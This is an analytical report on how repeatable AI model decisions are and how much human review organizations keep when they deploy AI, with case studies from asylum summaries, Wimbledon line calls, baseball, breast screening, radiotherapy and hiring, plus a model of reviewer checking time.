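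Differences this small rarely matter, because the most probable token is usually much more probable than the next. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can reverse their order. The model calculates each later token from text that includes the chosen one, so one small change can lead to a different answer. Rounding could also affect a fixed classifier on a shared server, but the classifier makes only one comparison per case, so the outcome would change only if the score fell almost exactly on the threshold.

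Horace He gave the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference is harmless, but the same mechanism could change the decision on a borderline claim from "pay" to "refuse". When He switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

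The remedy slows processing. In a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, another program for running models, adopted the same approach less than two weeks later.

An organization that rents a model over the internet can't install the remedy itself. *GYROval* (2026) quotes documentation in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic". Some suppliers don't let customers turn off random sampling at all, and a firm could set the temperature to 0 and still get random sampling without knowing it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test in which the author sent GPT-5.5 a temperature setting that the model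 doesn't support and got a normal answer instead of an error message.

Turning off sampling can also replace noise with systematic error. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer in a certain case and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. With sampling, it is right in two runs out of five on average, but at temperature 0 it is wrong every time, apart from occasional rounding effects. *GYROval* cites a warning by Miller that lowering the temperature may reduce variance only by "injecting bias". In *LLM4Trust* (2026), which ran each task five times, lower temperatures made answers more consistent but had no clear relation to accuracy.

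### Repeatability in document work

Near-ties are more common in some work than in others, so repeatability varies widely by task. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, running every input three times at temperature 0. The table shows results for five of the tasks, averaged across the models and three setups of the tool.

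| Task | Accuracy | Items on which all three runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fixed fields from fund documents | 100% | 99.3% |
| Screening names against a reference list | 98.3% | 100% |
| Classifying clients under EU rules | 88.9% | 96.9% |
| Checking whether balances reconcile | 79.9% | 90.6% |
| Comparing several documents | 88.1% | 53.3% |

Ahuja gives no repeatability figure for the sixth task, summarizing a long document, because two runs never produce identical prose and any measure of overlap would need an arbitrary cut-off. This omission matters because summarizing is one of the most common uses of language models.

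In name screening, the tools gave the same answers in all three runs but were wrong on nearly 2% of items. Repeating the task could not have revealed these mistakes, and a single missed name can breach the rules. In document comparison, the answers for almost half the items changed between runs.

Ahuja argues that firms accept tools after a demonstration that tests too little. Of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 could get every item right on one case in one run. Only 32 of those 57 met a stricter standard of 99% accuracy, identical answers across runs, genuine citations and confidence ratings that separated right answers from wrong ones. Most of the other 25 were not accurate enough, but three failed on repeatability alone. Ahuja therefore proposes running the same input three times before accepting a tool, which would cost almost nothing.

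Running a system three times on each of several hundred cases gives a good estimate of how repeatable it is overall, but three runs are too few to show much about any single case. If a model changes its answer to a case one time in ten, three runs will all agree about 73% of the time. For the two versions of Feynman's birthplace, they would agree about 98% of the time.

Ahuja also estimated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep errors below 1%. Without confidence ratings, a reviewer would have to check all of it, because they had no basis for skipping anything. Requiring the tool to give citations and confidence ratings cut the share to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool check its own work did not detectably improve repeatability. These results come from one researcher with a modest sample. Most of the documents were artificial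 and tidier than real ones, so results on real files would probably be worse.

### Steady averages, changing cases

Many studies report that a model's average score barely changes between runs, but this is limited evidence of consistency because individual answers can change without moving the average. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for AI agents, reports repeated runs of the same 1,540 questions at temperature 0. One run got 1,200 right and the next got 1,199. The score on questions about time fell by almost a percentage point while the scores in two other categories rose, so more than one answer must have changed. If a benefits office used a system that behaved this way, its budget would stay stable, but which claimants lost out would depend on the run.

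A model's average error can also be stable but large. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had a model mark answers to 1,151 physics questions at several temperatures. At every temperature, its marks were off by an average of about 11% of the marks available when it had a correct solution to compare against, and about 36% when the solution was false. The model would have passed a test of stability alone in both conditions.

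Small instabilities add up when a decision has many parts. If a grader repeats its rating of each item on a list 99% of the time, and the ratings vary independently, a list of 20 items will come out exactly the same only about 82% of the time. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses language models to grade attempts at open research problems, and a submission passes only if it meets every relevant item on a list. The study has two recent models grade 52 submissions four times each, and it sensibly measures agreement separately for single items, pass decisions and overall grades.

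Findings differ somewhat on how much temperature 0 helps. According to *M-GATE* (2026), it greatly reduces variation, leaving it only on the few items where two answers are nearly tied. But *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested ten models five times each, and the one model set to temperature 0 was no more consistent than the nine with ordinary sampling. These findings are compatible because the second study compared different models and tested each around the point where it began to fail, where near-ties should be most common. Borderline cases in an office are probably similar, and they are also the cases on which employees disagree.

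### Rewording, updates and the library study

Rewording a prompt usually changes a model's output more than rerunning the same prompt does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) counted the different texts that two older, small models produced at temperature 0. For GPT-4o-mini, the number of different texts was about 24% of the number of runs when the input stayed the same, and 57% when it changed slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. This measure counts any change of phrasing, including harmless ones, so it overstates the noise that matters for decisions.

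A cataloguing experiment at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries shows that changing the instructions can alter the facts in a model's output. Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026), in *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, gave five models scanned pages from 87 old dissertations and asked for catalogue records, using 12 versions of the instructions. In one example, the model, the title page and the basic instructions stayed the same, and only the requested file format changed. The records in two formats had the correct date, 1759, but the record in the third had 1770. One record also included a height of 22 cm, although the scans contained nothing to measure it by, and another had links to Library of Congress entries that looked right at a glance but were wrong or didn't exist.

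Arana-Catania and Jefferies conclude that the models' errors were less regular than human ones. A cataloguer who misunderstands a rule will tend to break it on every card, so a supervisor who finds the mistake once can correct the whole batch. The models' errors appeared in some records and not in others, even when the items were similar. If this holds more widely, an employer who replaces trained staff with a language model to gain consistency could end up with less of it.

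The evidence for this is thin, however. It comes from inspecting the models' records, and the study did not measure cataloguers' errors in the same way. The 5,220 outputs amount to one run for each combination of record, model and instructions, so ordinary variation between runs could have caused the wrong date, rather than the file format. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, are no longer the best available. The noise audits described earlier also found experts very inconsistent in work that requires judgement rather than following cataloguing rules.

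Updates are a separate risk because the supplier often controls them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay marking, found that moving to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. On a 1,000-point scale that would be 130 points, enough that similar essays marked before and after an update could get quite different scores. An organization can ask to stay on one version, but during the study a supplier withdrew a version the researchers were using. Marking the same 20 essays before and after each change caught four of the five shifts the researchers found. All this evidence comes from a single hosting platform, and changes to the platform's software may have contributed to the shifts.

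The same audit tested a popular remedy for noise, running the model several times and averaging the scores. Averaging made the scores steadier but no more accurate, because it leaves systematic error unchanged. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) notes that, conversely, a model can agree with human markers on average and still vary from run to run.

### Asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

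The UK Home Office has used a language model in its work deciding asylum claims without publishing any measurement of the model's repeatability. Since April 2026, caseworkers have had a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says the tool aims to reduce caseworkers' mental load and help them understand a case faster. These aims, rather than consistency, were the stated reason for adopting it. In the pilot, caseworkers who used it took 23 minutes less on average to review transcripts, a 32% reduction.

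During the pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and they removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. After the launch, checking became rare. The campaign organization Open Rights Group spent six months collecting ministers' answers, letters and responses to freedom of information requests. Its report *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* states that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, or 203 summaries out of an estimated 70,000 cases, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of those 203 summaries, 22% (about 45) failed an initial assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went through a second stage also failed.

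Open Rights Group compares failure rates of 22% and 15% (30 out of 203) with the pilot's 9%. If the experts chose the 203 at random, the margin of error is about six points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 9% to 22%. But it's unclear what counted as a failure or how the two stages were related, so a stricter test might explain the rise. Open Rights Group also wants AI banned from immigration decisions, and its claim that the summaries get no quality assurance is hard to reconcile with the expert checks it counts.

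A faulty summary doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. In the pilot, a sample of decisions was about as sound with the tool as without it. But the tool saves less time if caseworkers read the whole transcript. The pilot summaries were also slow to check because they had no references to the transcript.

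The failure rates measure accuracy, and the Home Office evaluation reports no test of whether the tool would include the same facts if it summarized one transcript twice. On whether like cases were treated alike, the pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test other characteristics fully. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) quotes a Home Office assurance that the tool "does not learn and change based on user interaction", but this doesn't cover changes that the supplier makes to the model.

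Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. In an answer dated the day after the tool became operational, Norris described arrangements for its ongoing evaluation as still "being set out". In June 2026 the UK's information regulator, the ICO (2026), upheld the Home Office's refusal to release information about its evaluation of AI pilots in asylum work.

### Buying consistency without measuring it

Suppose an insurer replaces its claims handlers with a language model to make its decisions more consistent, but never tests whether they are. If the model would decide 3% of cases differently on a second run, 300 of every 10,000 claimants get a result that depends on chance. The handlers may well have been less consistent, since the claims adjusters in the noise audit differed so widely. The insurer can find out which is more consistent only by giving the same files to both.

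Variation is also harder to notice in a model than among staff. A manager can compare handlers' average decisions and find one who is unusually harsh, but a model's decisions are all recorded under the same name, and each claimant sees only one run. An insurer that believes it has bought a uniform system may doubt complaints that similar claims had different results.

That belief can also lead the insurer to choose the wrong checks. The insurer can learn a lot about a formula by testing one example of each type of claim, because the rest will follow the same rule. But if a model's errors are intermittent, a correct answer on one claim is weak evidence about the next, so the insurer needs a larger sample. It also can't count on one correction to fix the errors it finds.

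If an AI system's decisions were never uniform, the case for restricting overrides is also weaker. An override may just replace one variable judgement with another, and the reviewer's could be better. An employer who cites consistency as a reason to remove reviewers therefore needs to have measured the system's consistency on the employer's own cases, and again after every update.

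## How much human review consistency-driven deployments keep

An employer that buys AI for consistency has a reason to stop staff from changing the AI's answers, but can often afford to keep those staff. No published study appears to have grouped AI systems by why they were adopted and compared how much of their output people review. The evidence consists of arguments, some experiments on how customers react to automation, and accounts of individual systems.

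Four kinds of work have accounts detailed enough to compare: calling balls in sport, screening for breast cancer, outlining organs before radiotherapy, and interviewing job applicants. The adopters mostly talked about accuracy or workload, and rarely about consistency itself. Those who talked about accuracy at least saw the problem as human judgement rather than its cost.

### Reasons to expect less review

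Suppose an insurer installs a pricing system because its underwriters quote very different premiums for the same policy. If an underwriter then changes one of the system's quotes, the manager who bought the system will see the change as a return of the old problem, and may start counting overrides and asking for a written reason for each. An insurer that installed the same system to save on wages doesn't object to its underwriters' judgement, so it will welcome a correction from any underwriter who has time to make one.

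The case for buying the system can also make human review look illogical. The manager probably got the money by showing that the system beat the underwriters in a trial, so someone will ask why the firm still pays underwriters to check it. A less accurate reviewer can still help if they make different mistakes from the system. If the system misses 10% of bad risks, an underwriter misses 20%, and the misses are unrelated, only 2% get past both. But the underwriter must also avoid spoiling too many good quotes, and the studies of hiring managers and bail judges suggest that many reviewers overrule good decisions too often.

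A firm could restrict overrides and still have people read the quotes, but it may not go on paying reviewers who can't change anything.

Pressure from customers may differ too. Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, found that customers rated an identical service lower when a bot provided it, because they believed firms automate to cut costs at customers' expense. The penalty disappeared when the firm shared its savings through discounts, and customers rated the service higher when the bot was clearly better than a person.

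*Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues, 2023) reports six laboratory and field experiments. According to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), participants dealt with either a person or a bot in settings such as coffee shops, hotel booking and phone services, then rated the service and the firm. The researchers told some participants that their chatbot was human, which separated the effect of believing they were dealing with a bot from the effect of the service itself. In the experiment where the bot did better than the human, it answered every question and was far faster.

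If people distrust automation because they suspect cost-cutting, a firm that can credibly claim to want better decisions should face fewer demands to keep a person in charge. This is an inference, because the experiments measured satisfaction and attitudes to the firm, not whether customers wanted someone to check the bot. How people react when ordering coffee is also a poor guide to how they would react to having an insurance claim refused.

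In the experiments, customers assumed by default that firms adopted AI to cut costs, so a firm that adopts it for consistency starts out under the same suspicion and has to demonstrate the improvement. Customers can see within a minute that a chatbot is fast. Consistency is much harder to demonstrate, because each customer sees only one decision and can't compare it with anyone else's.

### Reasons to expect more review

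The opposite argument is about the budget. Suppose an employee needs 30 minutes to handle a claim and 10 minutes to check the system's answer. If the insurer has every answer checked, it saves 20 minutes a claim instead of 30. Losing a third of the savings is a problem for a manager who promised them to the board, but not for one who promised more consistent decisions.

A perfectly rational employer would ignore the difference, because ten minutes of checking costs the same at both insurers, and each should pay for it only if catching the errors is worth more. The argument therefore depends on managers being held to what they promised, which seems realistic.

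How much human review remains also depends on who runs the system. A laboratory, factory or hospital that buys equipment for quality often has staff who already test new machines before use, sample their output and test them again after a change. These staff are likely to check AI the same way, but a project meant to save wages may never involve them. This explanation is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of regulation, because strong quality departments tend to exist where the law or a profession demands checks anyway.

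### Line calls at Wimbledon

Wimbledon fits the first set of reasons closely. Before 2025, line judges called balls in or out, and players who disagreed could ask for an electronic review. In 2025 the tournament replaced the line judges with a live version of the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye, which uses AI to analyse footage from up to 18 cameras. After testing the system during the 2024 tournament, the All England Club (2024), which runs Wimbledon, said it was "seeking maximum accuracy" and that players would get the conditions they already had at other events.

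*Wimbledon's AI judges receive mixed reviews from players and fans* (Crowley, 2025) quotes the tournament's chief executive, Sally Bolton, as saying, "It's not a money-saving exercise". The number of line judges nevertheless fell from 300 to 80. Those who stayed assist the chair umpires and step in if the system fails.

Nobody routinely reviews the system's calls. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that players lost the right to challenge and that officials did not use video replays in 2025. Under the rules, the chair umpire decides when the system makes no call, and the players replay the point if the umpire can't tell whether the ball was in. These rules give the umpire no general power to correct a wrong call.

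The backup worked badly on 6 July 2025, during a match on Centre Court between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. The system's operators mistakenly switched off tracking on part of one side of the court for a whole game, and the system missed three calls. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, made two of them himself without knowing that the system was off. The third was on a shot by Kartal that landed well beyond the baseline. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and Helwerth halted the match, made a telephone call and ordered a replay of the point.

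A correct call would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game and a 5–4 lead in the first set. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match. Pavlyuchenkova said afterwards that Helwerth had admitted that he saw the ball land out.

Helwerth had the authority to call that ball but apparently lacked the information or confidence to use that authority. *Wimbledon chiefs retain confidence in line-calling tech despite Sunday's blunder* (Crooks, 2025) reports that Bolton blamed a breakdown in communication between the umpire and the review official. The system's design made the breakdown worse. It announces "out" and "fault" but stays silent when a ball is in, so an umpire can't easily tell whether it is switched off or has judged every ball good.

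The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking, and said the error "cannot now be repeated", according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025). The change addressed one cause of failure but gave nobody a new way to notice others.

Elliot's *Wimbledon suffers another AI technology malfunction as ball wrongly called a fault* describes a different malfunction within days. During a quarter-final, the system called "fault" on a forehand by Taylor Fritz that had landed well inside the court, apparently because it was still tracking the serve. The umpire, Louise Azemar-Engzell, stopped the rally and ordered a replay. An alert umpire can evidently keep an absurd call from deciding a point, but a call that is wrong by a few millimetres gives the umpire no obvious sign of an error.

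For 2026 the club introduced video review of the chair umpire's judgement calls, such as whether a ball had bounced twice. Players on six courts could request it as often as they liked, according to All England Club's *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026* (2026), which also announced scoreboard signals for "out" and "fault" calls. But players still could not challenge line calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026).

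In June 2026 a fault in the line-calling system stopped play on every court at Wimbledon qualifying, Herman reported for Reuters. One match was delayed at set point for more than an hour, according to tennis.kiwi's *Lulu Sun falls just short after bizarre stoppage at Wimbledon qualifying* (2026). The organizers apparently preferred to wait for the system rather than let umpires call the lines.

Several players, including Emma Raducanu and Belinda Bencic, said in 2025 that some of the calls were wrong. They may have been mistaken, since a player running across the court has a poor view of the line. But the new arrangement produces no public count of the machine's errors comparable to the one the old challenges produced for line judges.

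### Balls and strikes in baseball

Major League Baseball (MLB) also wanted fewer wrong calls and uses cameras from the same supplier, but the umpire behind home plate still calls each pitch a ball or a strike. Since the start of the 2026 season, the pitcher, catcher or batter has been able to challenge that call, and the system then compares the pitch with a strike zone scaled to the batter's height. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed, and a challenge takes about 15 seconds, according to MLB (2025).

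Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges over the season, or 4.35 a game, and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The overturn rate is far above the umpires' overall error rate because players challenge calls that look wrong. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls. If that share held all season, the machine changed about 1.4% of those calls.

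MLB gave up some consistency for this. Two identical pitches can get different calls if only one team challenges, or if a team has already used up its challenges. The league's commissioner, Rob Manfred, said players strongly preferred challenges to a machine calling every pitch. John Stanton, who chairs the committee that approved the format, praised it for "retaining the human element". Wimbledon's chair, Debbie Jevans, also said the players there had wanted the new system. In both sports, the wish for better calls did not determine how much work people kept, and the players' preferences may have mattered more.

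Nobody reviews the machine's rulings in baseball either. MLB's announcement mentions no appeal after the machine rules on a challenge. But it decides only 2.6% of calls, so it can do less damage than if it decided all of them, and the umpires' calls would provide a comparison if its rulings began to drift.

### Breast screening with an extra reader or one fewer

Breast cancer screening is a closer test, because programmes have used the same kind of AI for opposite purposes. In much of Europe, two radiologists separately read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and further discussion settles disagreements. Radiologists miss some cancers that a colleague would have caught, so the second reading is already a way to correct for uneven judgement.

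A Hungarian screening provider kept both radiologists who read each mammogram and added AI to find more cancers (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*). After the two radiologists had finished, the AI flagged suspicious mammograms among those they had cleared. Another radiologist then looked at each flagged mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

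Depending on the phase of the rollout, the extra step found 7 to 16 more cancers per 10,000 women and led to 16 to 30 more recalls. The programme was meant to improve decisions, and it increased the radiologists' total reading work by 4% to 6%.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI mainly as a way to reduce reading work without missing more cancers. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a process in which AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and the places it had marked.

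Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI process found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading. It recalled 2.1% of women, compared with 1.9%, and needed 44% fewer readings. The researchers then counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, since screening had missed some of them. They reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the AI process missed many more cancers than double reading.

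Of the two programmes, the one aimed at finding more cancers kept more human review, which is consistent with the budget argument. But even in the labour-saving programme, a radiologist read every mammogram and had full power to disagree with the AI. The difference was between one reader and two or three, and having fewer readers did not obviously harm the Swedish women.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested what the additional readers added in a Stockholm study. They had two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women to compare different teams of readers. Radiologists discussed every mammogram that any of the three readers had flagged before deciding whether to recall the woman.

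| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, or one for every 3,700 women. Adding a second found another 8, or one for every 6,900. The AI and the two radiologists performed about equally well on their own, but each found cancers the other missed, which made the radiologists useful checkers. Whether 8 cancers justify a second reading of 55,581 mammograms depends on what else those radiologists could do with the time. A programme short of radiologists and one set on finding every cancer could reasonably decide differently.

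### Outlining organs for radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, and a computer uses the outlines to plan a dose that hits the tumour and spares the organs. Experts draw noticeably different outlines on the same scan, so a patient's plan depends partly on who drew them. The work is also slow, and hospitals have adopted AI outlining to make it both more consistent and faster. When Lin, Dou and colleagues (2019) had eight cancer specialists outline tumours behind the nose with and without AI, the AI cut the variation between specialists by 54.5% and the time by 39.4%.

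People normally review all of this output. In 2023 NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments and technology, recommended several AI outlining products for use while hospitals collect more evidence, provided that a health professional reviews the outlines. The reviewer can redraw any of them.

Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues (2020) measured how much staff redraw AI outlines in routine work. Over a year, an AI system outlined the organs of 103 patients with head and neck cancer, and the researchers compared its outlines with the ones staff approved after checking and editing. The median adjustment was under 2 millimetres for every organ, although staff moved parts of some outlines much further. They mostly moved the outlines outwards, because the AI tended to draw organs slightly too small.

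Review could reveal this systematic error. A single outline that is a millimetre too tight looks fine, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined a year of edits. They could not have found it if staff had approved the outlines without looking at them, or if the hospital had thrown away the originals.

The edits also give some support to the worry about relapse. Brouwer and colleagues analysed them by staff member and concluded that technologists needed continued training to keep to the guidelines. Some of the edits therefore probably reflected personal habit, the variation that hospitals hoped to reduce. Training technologists is a milder response than stopping them from editing.

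However, small edits don't reliably show careful review, because a reviewer who examined a good outline closely and one who barely looked would both leave it nearly unchanged. A hospital could tell them apart by having someone outline a sample of scans without seeing the AI's version, then checking whether the approved outlines are much closer to the AI's than these independent outlines are.

### Job interviews by AI

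Consistency is a strong argument for AI interviews, since human interviewers ask different candidates different things, but employers often give volume as their main reason. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied a vacancy for one type of junior software developer that drew almost 37,000 applicants. They randomly assigned 70% of them to a process that began with an AI interview and the rest to ordinary résumé screening.

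The interview tool came from micro1, a recruitment company where two of the four researchers worked. Each interview lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and the tool adapted its questions as it went. It then rated each skill as not familiar, junior, mid-level or senior. To pass, a candidate needed at least mid-level ratings in three programming skills and in soft skills, two years of experience, and a score indicating that cheating was unlikely.

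Of about 23,000 people invited, 5,560 completed the interview and 286 passed. Recruiters removed those who seemed to have cheated and chose 35 of the rest for an interview with a person who did not know how they had been selected. In that final round, 19 of the 35 (54%) passed, compared with 12 of another 35 (34%) whom recruiters had picked by the ordinary route. The gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 12, so chance could explain it.

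According to micro1, recruiters review the AI's report, the video and the transcript before deciding whether a candidate advances. In the experiment, however, recruiters chose only from the 286 candidates who had already reached the pass mark, about 5% of those interviewed. The study describes no human check on the other 5,274, so recruiters could reject candidates the AI had passed but had no occasion to reinstate any it had wrongly failed. The success rate in the last round doesn't reflect such mistakes either, because those candidates never reached that round.

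Applicants on the ordinary route got little careful human review. An algorithm scored every résumé from 0 to 100, and 1,400 applicants got the full 100. Recruiters could see the rest of each application, but they had about 11,000 applicants for 35 places. The AI interview may well have given candidates a fuller hearing than the ordinary route would have.

The AI interviewer also made interviews somewhat more consistent, whatever the reason for adopting it. Aka and colleagues compared transcripts of 575 AI interviews with 575 conducted by people for similar jobs. The AI interviews scored half a standard deviation higher for the quality of technical questions and two standard deviations higher for the flow of conversation, and they varied less from one to the next.

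An employer can have AI conduct interviews and leave the judging to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in every group. Applicants interviewed by AI got 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days. Research on formulas favours the opposite division of labour, in which people gather the facts and a rule combines them. Here, AI made the interviews more uniform, but recruiters could still add noise when they decided whom to hire.

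### What comparing the cases can settle

The table sets the main deployments side by side.

| Deployment | Main stated reason | Who reviews the machine's answers | Share reviewed | Power to override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon line calls | Accuracy | Chair umpire, as a backup | None routinely | Only when the system fails | Three missed calls in one game in 2025; no count of wrong calls |
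| Baseball challenges | Correcting umpires' mistakes | Nobody | None; the machine reviews about 2.6% of umpires' calls | None | 54% of challenged calls overturned |
| Breast screening, Hungary | Finding more cancers | An extra radiologist, after two have read | All AI alarms on mammograms the first two had cleared | Full | 0.7–1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women |
| Breast screening, MASAI | Less reading work | One radiologist, or two for the highest scores | All | Full | 6.4 cancers per 1,000 against 5.0; 44% fewer readings |
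| Organ outlines | Saving time and reducing variation | Radiotherapy staff | All | Full | Median edit under 2 mm |
| micro1 interviews | Too many applicants | Recruiters | The 5% who passed | Can reject a pass; no check on fails | 54% against 34% in the last round |

Adopting AI to improve decisions does not determine whether an organization keeps its human reviewers. Of the deployments compared here, Wimbledon had the least review of a fully automated decision, while Hungary had the most readers per case, and both sought better decisions. Adopters who wanted to save work also differed. MASAI kept a radiologist on every mammogram, while in the Home Office's asylum work, which aimed to save caseworkers' time, specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries.

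Other differences between deployments seem to predict human review better than motive does. In the three medical cases, a clinician is responsible for the patient, the law regulates the product, and there is time for someone to look at the image. In tennis, there isn't time to review every shot during a rally. Time is only part of the explanation, though, since tennis players used to challenge calls and baseball handles a challenge in 15 seconds.

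Comparing cases from the same field is more informative because many of these factors are the same. This report includes only two such pairs. In breast screening, the programme seeking quality kept more human readers than the one seeking to save work, but they were in different countries and used different products. In sport, two organizations with nearly the same aim chose opposite arrangements. Neither pair can show how much difference motive makes on average.

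The cases are also a skewed sample. Researchers study hospital systems and journalists cover Wimbledon, but an insurer that quietly stopped reviewing its automated claims would probably appear in neither kind of source. If consistency does lead employers to drop review, the clearest examples may be unreported. The stated reasons are open to doubt too, because a club that removes 220 line judges would be unlikely to publicize the savings.

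Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers who already survey firms about why they adopted AI could also ask what share of the AI's output a person checks and whether that person can change it. They could also run an experiment in which all managers receive the same description of a system and its error rate, but half are told the firm bought it to save money and half are told it was to make decisions more consistent. Each manager would divide a fixed budget between reviewers and other uses. Because only the stated motive would differ, a gap in reviewer spending between the two groups would measure how the motive affects what managers plan, though not necessarily what they later do.

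## Why people check a dependable system less

An employer can keep all its reviewers and still end up with very little review. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of a system's answers in the first week may only glance at them after three months in which nearly all were right.

One explanation is that reviewers learn checking rarely finds anything, so they spend the time on something more useful. Another is that their attention fails, so they look without noticing errors or forget to look, even though they mean to check properly. The remedy depends on the cause. Reviewers who are deliberately saving time will check more if errors become easier to find or the penalty for missing one increases. If their attention is failing, a bigger penalty may achieve little, and the employer would do better to change the job, for instance by taking away other tasks.

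### When checking is worth the time

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who makes the best use of their time, using mathematics that B. O. Koopman developed in the 1940s to plan searches for the US Navy. The reviewer spends *V* minutes checking an AI system's draft, which contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and each minute of searching is equally likely to succeed as long as the error hasn't been found. The chance of finding the error within *V* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). If κ is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten.

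Repairing an error takes *R* minutes. An escaped error costs *c* minutes later, for whoever has to deal with it. Apart from the time spent instructing the system and waiting for it, the expected total for each draft is:

total = *V* + *q* × *R* × (1 − e^(−*V*/κ)) + *q* × *c* × e^(−*V*/κ)

The three terms are, in order, the costs of checking, repair and escaped errors. The reviewer wants the *V* that minimizes their total.

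Consider the first minute of checking. The draft contains an error with probability *q*, the reviewer finds it in that minute with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The minute is therefore worth *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes, which is more than it costs only if

*q* > κ/(*c* − *R*)

If κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 (an error that takes ten hours to fix), the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. The reviewer should not check at all if fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain errors.

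Each further minute of checking is worth less than the one before, because the reviewer has probably already found the error if there was one. Checking stops being worthwhile when the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error, *q* × e^(−*V*/κ), falls to the threshold. The best checking time is therefore *V* = κ × ln(*q* / threshold). The table applies this formula to the same example.

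| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts that leave with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

The last column barely changes. When a better system cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, the reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time, spending 11.5 fewer minutes on each draft, and clients receive just as many faulty drafts as before. Fewer faulty drafts reach clients only when the system is so good that the reviewer stops checking altogether.

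The third column shows that when a system's error rate is 1%, the best possible reviewer would catch 15% of its errors, even though that catch rate looks negligent. A low catch rate is therefore poor evidence of complacency unless the person auditing the reviewer also knows how much checking was worth doing.

An employer that wants fewer errors to escape will do better by making errors easier to find than by using a moderately better system. Halving κ to 2.5 minutes halves the threshold to 0.42%, and also lowers the share of faulty drafts that go out. The Home Office's pilot asylum summaries made errors harder to find because they gave no references to the transcript.

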